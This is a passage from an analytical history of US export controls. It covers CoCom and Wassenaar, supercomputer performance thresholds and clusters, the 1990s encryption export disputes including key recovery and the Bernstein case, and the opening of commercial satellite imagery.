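Allied trade is another explanation. In 1982 American officials angered the allies by trying to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American parts or technology. Wallerstein and Snyder say the dispute made the other members suspicious of American motives for years. Foreign manufacturers also began to avoid American components so that they could resell their products without American permission. But the allies still wanted CoCom, with fewer controls. The National Academies found strong support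 among them for a common system, and they stayed in CoCom through the disputes of the 1980s.

The timing suggests that the Soviet collapse, more than the spread of technology, ended CoCom. Technology spread throughout CoCom's existence, but its members did not steadily loosen their controls. They approved major sales of car and semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union during the détente of the early 1970s, tightened the rules after the invasion of Afghanistan, and loosened them again after 1989. These changes followed relations with Moscow more closely than they followed the supply of substitutes.

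If the Soviet Union had survived as an adversary, CoCom would probably have continued with the shorter list its European members and Japan had long wanted. Diffusion and allied trade help explain why CoCom's successor was weaker. By 1994 the United States could no longer use Marshall Plan aid or a monopoly on advanced products to persuade other governments to accept a veto over their exports, and there was no common enemy to justify the veto.

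### Wassenaar and the test after CoCom

CoCom's former members and other countries, including Russia, agreed on a replacement in December 1995 at Wassenaar, near The Hague. The Wassenaar Arrangement, like CoCom, keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. By 2015 it had 41 member states. They revise the lists by consensus each December, and each government then puts the changes into its own regulations.

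No member can veto another's sale. Each government makes its own licensing decisions and tells the others about some of its sales and refusals. The arrangement has no officially named target, and its purpose is to promote openness about arms transfers and prevent destabilizing build-ups. New controls require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block one.

The foreign availability test survived CoCom, but hardly anyone used it. In 2014 SEMI, a trade association of chip-equipment makers, petitioned the Commerce Department over machines for anisotropic plasma dry etching, which uses electrically charged gas to cut fine, straight-sided features into silicon. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* reported that the resulting assessment was the first in more than 20 years.

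SEMI filed its claim on 16 July, after years of talks with the government, and submitted an analysis of a Chinese manufacturer's capability. Commerce opened the case on 8 September and, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), asked the public for the names and models of comparable Chinese machines. The control covered equipment that could produce features of 65 nanometres or less with a set degree of evenness across the wafer, so the Chinese machines had to do the same.

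The department announced a positive finding on 9 February 2015 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015), five months after opening the case and within the time limit. It also gave the State Department a proposal to submit to the Wassenaar members. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), published in May, made the machines and their related software and technology eligible for an exception for civilian customers.

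SEMI got a faster answer than the wafer-saw makers but a smaller concession. Its members could now sell to civilian chip factories in China without individual licences, but the machines stayed on the control list. In 2020 Commerce abolished the civilian exception for all products because it no longer trusted the distinction between civilian and military customers in countries such as China.

In the same May 2015 rule, the department also relaxed the control on certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, without a foreign availability finding. It moved the threshold from 95 to 45 nanometres to reflect advances in the industry, a change the Wassenaar members had already agreed to in their annual review. Exporters who can get a threshold changed this way have little reason to prove their case under the four criteria, which may be one reason they so rarely used the test.

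Congress kept a weaker version of the test in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the 1979 act. Commerce must have a process that lets a licence applicant ask whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity to make the control or licence refusal ineffective. The process must include a way to address the problem, but Congress did not require Commerce to remove the control.

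The Commerce Department has kept its older and more demanding regulations. In June 2026 they still cited the 1979 act as their authority and classified Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members since 2004, as controlled countries. They also gave "the former COCOM regime" up to four months to review proposals to lift a control.

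## High-performance computers: a control threshold that kept rising

Computer makers had an easier route to decontrol than the foreign availability test. Between 1993 and 2002, the US government seven times raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence.

Early supercomputers were easy to control. The American company Cray Research began selling them in the mid-1970s, and for years American firms made almost all of them. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) explains that a foreign government could hardly get or use one in secret, because the machines were large, few in number, and needed long-term support from their maker. Japan learned to build them in the early 1980s, but in 1984 it agreed with the United States to control sales to other countries, so buyers still had no independent supplier.

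The US government worried mainly about nuclear weapons design. A state that has already tested nuclear weapons can use a fast computer to simulate explosions and improve its designs with fewer tests.

### MTOPS and the four tiers

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated the rating from a machine's design, mainly the speed of its processors, without timing it on real work. From 1992 a computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested that Washington had acted alone and would agree only to 1,500. Commerce set its own licence requirement at that level in 1994.

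In January 1996 the administration raised that level to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers, using criteria that included their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States. Buyers in tier 1, which covered Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand, needed no licence. Tier 2 included South America, South Korea and much of Central Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

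The table gives the limits in MTOPS by the date of announcement. Some took effect about six months later.

| Announced | Start of controls (from 1996, military buyers in tier 3) | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | Tier 2 | Time to next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | | | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | | | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 42 months |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 20,000 | 7 months |
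| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 33,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 | 4 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Merged with tier 1 | 12 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | | Nearly 4 years, until a new measure |

The control threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling every 15 months on average. But officials left the 1996 limit unchanged for three and a half years and then made the whole increase in the next 30 months, doubling it every six months on average.

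### Faster chips, and more of them in each machine

By 2000 officials were setting each limit just above the machines they expected to be on general sale within about six months. In August of that year the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be common in early 2001. The President set the limit at 28,000. According to GAO, computer companies told the government that they would make tens of thousands of such chips and systems a month.

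In 2002 officials instead used a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and a rating of 190,000. That was about seven times the rating of the machine they had used in 2000, mainly because they counted four times as many processors. Faster processors accounted for less than a doubling. The 32-processor servers were expected to become common but did not. IT World Canada reported that GAO found only one company with such a system among the ten it surveyed and called the decision to raise the limit "analytically weak".

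### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by joining small ones together. In a cluster, ordinary networked computers each work on part of a problem and exchange results. A NASA project built the first Beowulf clusters in 1994. They ran Linux, an operating system anyone can copy for free.

In April 1998, a group at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a cluster called Avalon from 70 personal computers with Alpha processors and a set of network switches. Warren, Hagberg and colleagues report in *Avalon* that it cost $152,175, including 28 hours of labour to unpack the machines and plug them in. The operating system, compilers and other software tools were free. The computers arrived on 10 April and the cluster was running three days later.

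That week it solved a standard test problem, a large set of linear equations, at 19.3 billion operations per second. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers, placed it 314th that June. According to Tech Monitor, it used the same processor model as the Cray T3E, a commercial supercomputer.

An American company could have exported the parts of this machine more easily than the whole. Each processor had a theoretical peak of about 1,066 million operations per second. The comparison is rough because MTOPS ratings use a different formula, but a computer with one of these processors would have been well below the 2,000 MTOPS limit for a military buyer in China. The 68 processors that ran the test had a combined peak of 72,480 million, ten times the threshold at which a civilian buyer there needed a licence, and their measured speed was more than twice that threshold.

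Michael Warren, who led the Avalon project, said in a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory (1998) that a commercial computer as fast as Avalon cost well over a million dollars. A Chinese institute that bought one would have paid at least six times what Avalon cost and also needed a licence. By September the group had doubled the cluster, for $313,082 in all. Equivalent computing on the laboratory's central machines would have cost at least $45,000 a week, so the enlarged cluster paid for itself in about seven weeks.

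Bader (2021), in *Linux and Supercomputing*, denies that either the Beowulf or the Avalon cluster was a genuine supercomputer, though he has an interest in the question because he built a rival Linux system. Avalon reached only 27 percent of its theoretical peak on the test problem. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated in 2000 that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems cannot be split into parts that separate computers can work on at once, and clusters are too slow to be practical for some battlefield tasks.

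Clusters are also harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff have to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The four people who maintained Avalon together spent less than ten hours a week on it, but their group had been writing its own software for linking computers since about 1990. The free programs gave other users little of that experience. Los Alamos officials nevertheless told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters, and that laboratory staff were in touch with some of them. A research centre in Bangalore had a working cluster by 2000. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had put on its list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, was advertising its own cluster design.

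The Beowulf machines of 1994 were the first source of high performance that didn't require a seller's permission. For work that could easily be split among many processors, a cheap substitute became good enough between about 1998 and 2000. By then the government had already relaxed its rule several times, mostly because single machines had become more powerful.

### The audits of 1998 to 2000

The executive branch justified the 1996 limits with a study it had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They weighed the difficulty of tracking a machine against what government and industry would pay to do it, so a computer could count as uncontrollable even if controlling it was physically possible. Small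 machines that dealers sell in large numbers are hard to follow, and after about two years, when the first owners begin to replace them, the maker loses track of where they go.

GAO was not persuaded. Its auditors wrote in September 1998 that the Stanford team had never calculated those costs, and that its estimate of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The government had also asked the team to assess what China or Russia could do with the computers, but the team did not, saying it lacked the data. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 when the study concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled.

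GAO then examined foreign suppliers. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules. Three Japanese companies competed with them, but two said they sold nothing to tier 3 countries. One German and one British company sold mainly within Europe, though the German one had some tier 3 customers. The Japanese, German and British governments had controls similar to the American ones, and GAO believed that the computers Russia, China and India had developed were limited. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

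After President Clinton raised the limits again in July 1999, GAO told a Senate committee that it could not assess his justification. He had called the machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that no law or regulation defined. GAO agreed that more powerful computers were becoming easier to get but could not say whether this meant the government had to relax its controls.

In December 2000 GAO went further and called the control system ineffective. Clusters of uncontrolled computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. The President had discussed clusters in his reports to Congress without mentioning that they could exceed the limit.

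The 1998 and 2000 findings are compatible because the auditors asked different questions. In 1998 they asked whether a Chinese institute could buy a finished machine from a seller outside American control, and for the most part it could not. In 2000 they asked whether the institute could get the same computing power by any means, and it could, by assembling the machine itself, even from American parts. Companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, and the government left most other components for machines with four or eight processors uncontrolled. A cluster of American parts would not count as a foreign source under the statutory test, even though it would give the institute the same computing power.

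The United States had some power over these parts because American companies made most of the processors. But ordinary personal computers used the same chips, so controlling them would have meant licensing a large part of the everyday computer trade. Manufacturers all over the world made network switches, and nobody could withdraw Linux from the internet. The administration claimed that control was impossible, but in effect it had judged that control would cost too much. That judgement was probably right for the lower speeds, but officials owed Congress an account of what they were giving up. GAO counted 172 military uses run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the President's August 2000 report covered 22 of them.

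### What fast computers were still worth

Some buyers still went to great trouble to get American machines. After the United States refused several licences for Russian nuclear work, 17 computers reached a Russian weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Russia moved the computers to a commercial centre after two years of negotiation. The purchase does not prove that Russia lacked a substitute, since a laboratory may prefer a supported machine to a cluster its own staff must maintain.

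In June 1998 the Department of Energy judged that China had the most to gain from using such computers in nuclear weapons work, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before because they had just collected data from their own nuclear tests. A new nuclear state could design its simple first weapons on personal computers. The value of a fast machine therefore depended on test data and specialised programs, which governments kept secret. In 2001 the Defense Science Board recommended that the government rely on software controls, which it thought worked better than MTOPS limits.

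Computer exports also gave the United States a small inducement to offer China. China had refused to let American officials check on site how buyers used exported high-technology goods, but it agreed in 1998. The checks worked poorly. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 computer inspections were overdue and that China had refused access to some advanced machines. Some of the overdue inspections were of computers no longer fast enough to need a licence.

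Congress kept the limits in place longer than the executive branch wanted. Under a law it passed in 1997, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling computers above a set performance level to tier 3 countries, and the President had to justify each increase in that level. Clinton said in January 2001 that he would rather end the controls but that the law required them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

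By 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so sixteen of the fastest together reached the 190,000 limit on paper. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members approved a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision arithmetic, measured in trillions of operations per second. The United States still had to write it into its own regulations.

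## Strong encryption: free software against export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A laboratory that built a cluster still had to buy the computers, but encryption software costs nothing to copy, so a single program posted on the internet could reach anyone with a connection. For much of the twentieth century, governments kept most of the expertise in encryption to themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to preserve that advantage, mainly by limiting what American companies could sell abroad.

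Until the 1990s the US government classed nearly all encryption products as munitions. The State Department had to license each sale, and the exporter had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that the law did not require officials to ask whether refusing a sale would keep the product from the buyer. They write as participants in the dispute. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had opposed the government's encryption plans, and Diffie had helped invent the method that made those plans hard to carry out.

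The United States never had exclusive control of encryption. In the Second World War, it licensed a field cipher machine from a foreign firm, Hagelin. Its leverage in the 1990s came from American companies' dominance of the world market for computers and software. If those companies left strong encryption out of their products, most people would never use it.

### Why 40-bit keys were weak

An encryption key is a string of bits, or 0s and 1s. Someone who intercepts a message and knows the encryption method can try every possible key until one produces readable text. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2^16 (65,536) times as many.

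Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month. The table scales up from that figure and adds a much faster machine that tries a trillion keys a second. The times are for trying every key, and finding the right one takes half as long on average.

| Key length | Number of keys | Personal computer of 1992 | A trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
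| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 month | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 5,500 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.4 million years | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^25 years | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export products with 40-bit keys and refused most stronger ones. One office computer could break a 40-bit key in a month, while a foreign customer's product plans or personnel records stay sensitive for much longer. An intelligence agency had far better equipment. A 56-bit key was safer for a while. If computers double in speed every 18 months, each doubling offsets one bit of key length, so a 56-bit key would become as easy to break as a 40-bit key had been after 24 years, and a 128-bit key after 132 years.

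Diffie and Landau observe that very strong encryption systems seemed no more expensive to build or run than weak ones, so anyone could offer strong encryption cheaply. Once a key is too long for anyone to try every possibility, a longer one gives the user no further benefit. American companies therefore could not outdo a free 128-bit program by selling stronger encryption.

The NSA also had reason to worry about encryption it could break. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording, which is much harder when they are scrambled. Diffie and Landau argue that encrypting even a few percent of the world's communications with 40-bit keys would have created a formidable barrier to intelligence gathering. While few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out and the agency could record it for later. Controls that kept encryption rare were therefore useful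 to the NSA even if a determined person could find a strong program elsewhere.

### How strong encryption got out

In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key by some safe route. With the new method, each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner's private key will decrypt it. A year later three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a working version called RSA, after their initials.

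The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified data. IBM had earlier developed a cipher with a 128-bit key, but after talks with the NSA it reportedly offered the government one with a 56-bit key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on cryptographic research. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment, so export controls became the main way to slow the spread of strong encryption.

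In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that Zimmermann claimed he would share it only with other Americans, but it quickly spread around the world. He could not recall it, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight AI model. Customs officials opened a formal investigation in 1993 because the government treated posting a program online as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

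MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, so that a reader abroad could turn it back into a program. The US government did not challenge the book, apparently because the First Amendment protects publishing. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk of the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk.

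After the Commerce Department took over regulation of most encryption exports at the end of 1996, a printed book of source code could still be exported without a licence, but the same code on a disk could not. The department reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

Few people used PGP. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, told Jarvis and Martin that it was "way, way too hard for the average person to use". Mitch Kapor agreed, though he had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the controls. For people who cared enough about secrecy to learn it, PGP was a good substitute, and they included some of the people the government most wanted to watch. Everyone else needed encryption that came with the software they already had.

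Companies outside the United States were selling encryption too. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an industry lobby, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 used DES. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), which argues for strong encryption, cites a June 1999 George Washington University survey that found over 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products in nearly 70 countries. Distributors may sell other companies' products, so the number of independent makers was smaller. The foreign products were comparable in quality to American ones, on average, according to the survey.

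The Commerce Department disagreed. *Encryption*, its Bureau of Export Administration's account of the controls in 1997, cites a 1995 study done with the NSA that found claims of widespread foreign availability inaccurate. The account adds that American companies dominated the market and that their encryption was generally better.

Both sides had an interest in the answer, since the association's members wanted to export more and Commerce was defending its own policy. Their claims are compatible, because the number of products on sale does not measure how many people used them, and a dominant seller can still have rivals. By 1993 a determined buyer could get DES from a foreign company, while most people still used whatever encryption came with American software.

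### The key recovery offer of 1996

The Clinton administration looked for a way to allow stronger encryption and still read what people encrypted. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls with an 80-bit key. The government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two federal agencies so that investigators needed both halves to listen in. Only two of the 320 public comments were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that people could use the chip's encryption without letting the government listen in. By July 1996 the administration wanted private companies to hold the keys instead, a plan it called key recovery.

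On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. A memorandum that day cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the market to the American economy (White House, 1996). The move should have given exporters a new argument, because Commerce's controls, unlike the State Department's, were subject to the foreign availability test.

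But *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the order that accompanied the move, exempted encryption from the test. Clinton determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the government could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products when deciding on a licence but did not have to. Even a company that could prove a foreign rival was selling the same product could not make the government act on the proof.

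Companies were left with the offer Commerce made in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule published on 30 December. For two years from January 1997, a company could export 56-bit products after a single review if it filed a satisfactory plan to build or market products with key recovery. Key recovery had to let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The company had to renew its permission every six months by showing that it was meeting the milestones in its plan. Once it had key recovery products, it could export them with keys of any length to all but seven countries, if Commerce approved whoever held the keys.

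This gave the company an incentive, but its foreign customers would be using products that American officials could open. The company therefore had to consider what those customers would accept as well as what it would gain.

Permission to export 56-bit DES gained companies little. According to Diffie and Landau, DES was almost twenty years old, foreign companies were already selling it, and users around the world had come to think that keys should be 128 bits long. The permission was also temporary. After 1998, a company could support its existing 56-bit customers and sell them limited additional quantities, but new customers would have to accept key recovery or weaker encryption.

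The commitment was harder to value because nobody knew whether the products would sell. Companies told Commerce that key recovery had no market. They also argued that foreigners would not trust a product the US government could unlock and would turn to other suppliers. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined this argument closely. For example, a company might have left the keys for its Turkish sales in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts. He may be right that a compromise was possible, but customers with a foreign alternative had little reason to wait for one.

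Foreign governments could have removed that alternative by requiring key recovery from their own companies. In 1997 the administration asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse key recovery. France was in favour, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds, and the OECD's guidelines did not support it. In October the European Commission rejected it, arguing that people who feared monitoring might avoid doing business online. American companies that agreed to key recovery would have had to compete with European companies that had not.

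The administration also weakened its own bargain. In May 1997 it allowed exports of home banking software with keys of any length and no key recovery, because the law already required banks to give investigators information about transactions. This was sensible, but it let some of the customers who most needed strong encryption have it without any commitment.

By the end of September 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, 40 companies had filed plans to develop key recovery products. The bureau had approved 32 plans and rejected none, but only eight companies had submitted a product for review, and it had approved four. Companies could begin exporting 56-bit products as soon as Commerce accepted a plan, so it made sense to start exporting first and decide later how hard to work on key recovery. Nine months is too short to prove that they would never have delivered. Eleven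 companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, had formed a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members.

Members were not necessarily enthusiastic, however. In September 1997 RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the *New York Times* that the proposal was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later said that some members had joined because they did not want to say no to the government, while others wanted to help.

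In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit DES key with a machine it had built for the purpose. Two months later Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. In December, when the earlier offer of 56-bit exports in return for that promise was due to expire, the Bureau of Export Administration abolished the key recovery plans, the six-month reviews and the requirement to name someone to hold the keys. It also relaxed controls on stronger encryption for insurers, health organizations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Diffie and Landau call the September change "too little, too late". The government had used 56-bit exports as a reward, and by the time it dropped the condition few customers wanted 56-bit products.

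### Bernstein's case

After the 1996 order, companies could no longer challenge the controls by pointing to foreign products, but they could still argue that the controls were unconstitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had already sued the State Department on those grounds in 1995, with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He had noticed that the government restricted exports of encryption but allowed exports of hash functions, which show whether data has changed. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption method, and spent several years trying to get permission to publish it before he sued.

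Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. She later ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they let the government block speech before it was published. When the President moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she struck down the new rules too. A federal appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one in May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority objected that officials had "boundless discretion", no firm deadlines and no duty to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to make a computer do something, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

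The government avoided a final decision. It announced much looser rules on 16 September 1999, and two weeks later the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. After the new rules appeared in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original three judges. In February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code online. In other courts, Karn had lost his case over the floppy disk in 1996, but in April 2000 a second appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected source code.

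### Why the government gave way

Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, key length was no longer a major factor. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism. They could sell retail products to foreign governments too. Anyone could post freely available source code as long as they notified the Commerce Department. Companies still needed a licence to sell most other products to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau note that systems for protecting national communications networks, the main target of American interception, did not count as retail.

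Jarvis and Martin asked eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials, cryptographers, lobbyists and campaigners, why the government had given up on holding encryption keys. Most named industry as the reason. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, said everyone understood that the plan would fail if companies did not want it to work. Microsoft led much of the lobbying, often through trade associations, and argued that foreign customers would not buy products that gave the US government a key.

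Free software had little direct influence on this decision. McConnell described PGP as "background noise" in the policy debate. Baker said the NSA expected small companies' programs to contain mistakes it could exploit. But a lobbyist for the software publishers said his side was eager to show that strong encryption was already available around the world. Free programs and foreign products thus helped companies argue that the controls damaged American business without keeping encryption from anyone.

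Diffie and Landau give free software more weight because they are considering the late 1990s, when businesses had begun to use open-source operating systems. A company can strip encryption from its own product before export, but if a product's source code is public, foreign programmers can easily put encryption back, and the government has no manufacturer to hold responsible. Diffie and Landau also point to the Pentagon, which wanted to save money by buying commercial software but could get good security in it only if companies were free to sell the same software abroad.

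Jarvis and Martin treat the court cases and Congress as minor causes. Their evidence supports this for 1997, when the government was giving up on key recovery, but it bears less on the rules of 2000. McConnell told them that policy papers for senior officials never mentioned the court cases, but his time on the committee ended in 1997, two years before the appeals court ruled for Bernstein. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, thought the rulings were the main reason the government gave in, although he attributed this to wider public anger about privacy.

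Congress was also close to acting by 1999. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have relaxed the controls, had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Two of the five committees that considered it had adopted much stricter versions. Diffie and Landau describe the September 1999 announcement as a surrender that let the administration keep control of the rules, which it would have lost if Congress had changed the law. They add that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

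Other governments refused to adopt key recovery in 1997, which made it unattractive to American companies. But in December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which they had not previously restricted. This gave the administration some support for export controls just as it was abandoning key recovery.

That support weakened after a 1999 report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected of commercial spying. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports between member states and to its close trading partners, and in July the United States said it would match this for 23 countries. The European decision explains the American concession in July, but not the January rules, which came before it.

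Industry was probably the most important cause overall. The administration could have ignored it more easily if foreign governments had accepted key recovery. In 1999, the possibility that Congress or the courts would act gave the administration a reason to act first.

### What the controls delayed

People willing to learn PGP had strong free encryption from 1991, nine years before the United States dropped its limits on key length. Most people had no free program they could easily use, and they got strong encryption only after the limits were dropped and American companies could put it into ordinary products. The controls therefore failed early against determined users but restricted everyone else for much longer.

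Export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law did not limit key length. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. If a company sold a stronger version at home, foreign customers could also see that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau conclude that American policy held back the wide use of encryption for forty of its fifty years.

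They also blame the difficulty of fitting encryption into communication systems and the fact that it brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it. Export controls therefore did not cause all of the delay, and Apple and Google announced encryption by default on their phones only in September 2014, more than fourteen years after the rules changed. But companies designed much of the early software for email and online business while the controls were in force, and security is much harder to add to a finished system than to build in from the start.

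The NSA saw this kind of delay as the purpose of the policy. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that criminals and terrorists were now misusing strong encryption, as the agency had predicted. Outsiders cannot measure how much intelligence the controls preserved, because the records are secret. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost American companies between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a wide range that gives only a rough idea of the cost.

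The NSA also found other ways to access encrypted messages. Documents that its former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had deliberately weakened a method for generating random numbers, which encryption software uses to make keys. RSA had made that method the default in some of its products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that losing the public argument may have led the government to invest more in secret access.

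Some of the weak encryption outlasted the controls by fifteen years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, companies included a weak option to comply with the export rules. Most engineers stopped using it after 2000, but many left it in the software. In March 2015, researchers found that an attacker could force some browsers to use it. The attack, which they called FREAK, affected connections from Apple and Android devices to hundreds of thousands or even millions of websites.

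The weak option used 512-bit RSA keys. Public keys need to be much longer than ordinary ones, so a 512-bit RSA key is weaker than an ordinary 64-bit key. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours and then steal passwords. Two months later researchers discovered a similar attack, Logjam. Kehl and colleagues blame both attacks on the decision to have separate domestic and export encryption. The export rules explain why the weak option existed, but software makers had been free to remove it since January 2000.

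## Commercial satellite imagery and the end of the two-power monopoly

Nobody can recall a published satellite photograph, just as nobody could recall an encryption program once it was on the internet. But a photograph shows one place at one moment, so anyone who wants to know what is there today needs a new one. Satellite owners have therefore lost control of old images much faster than of recent ones.

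In the 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph the ground in detail from orbit, and both kept the results secret. Film from the American KH-7 satellites, which flew from 1963 to 1967, shows details as small as 0.6 metres. Companies now sell images of similar sharpness to newspapers, insurers and archaeologists.

### What different resolutions show

Analysts describe the sharpness of an image by its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table shows how a family car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would appear at three common resolutions.

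| Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels covering the car | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m × 10 m | Less than a tenth of one | Fields, oil slicks, large ships, flattened neighbourhoods |
| 2 m × 2 m | About 2 | New buildings, the spread of farmland |
| 0.4 m × 0.4 m | About 50 | Vehicles, small pits, damage to single buildings |

Zerbini and Fradley were archaeologists on an Oxford project that used satellite images to record threatened ancient sites. In *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, they explain that at 2-metre resolution they could follow new building and farming in the Palestinian territories but could not see looters' pits, which showed up at 0.5 metres. NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* compares 0.4 metres to the width of a racing bicycle's handlebars.

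### How the pictures came to market

The United States launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 and sold its images to anyone. Their resolution was only about 80 metres, but no other country sold anything similar until France launched SPOT, which offered 10-metre images, in 1986. By 1996 Russia was selling film photographs with a resolution of 2 metres.

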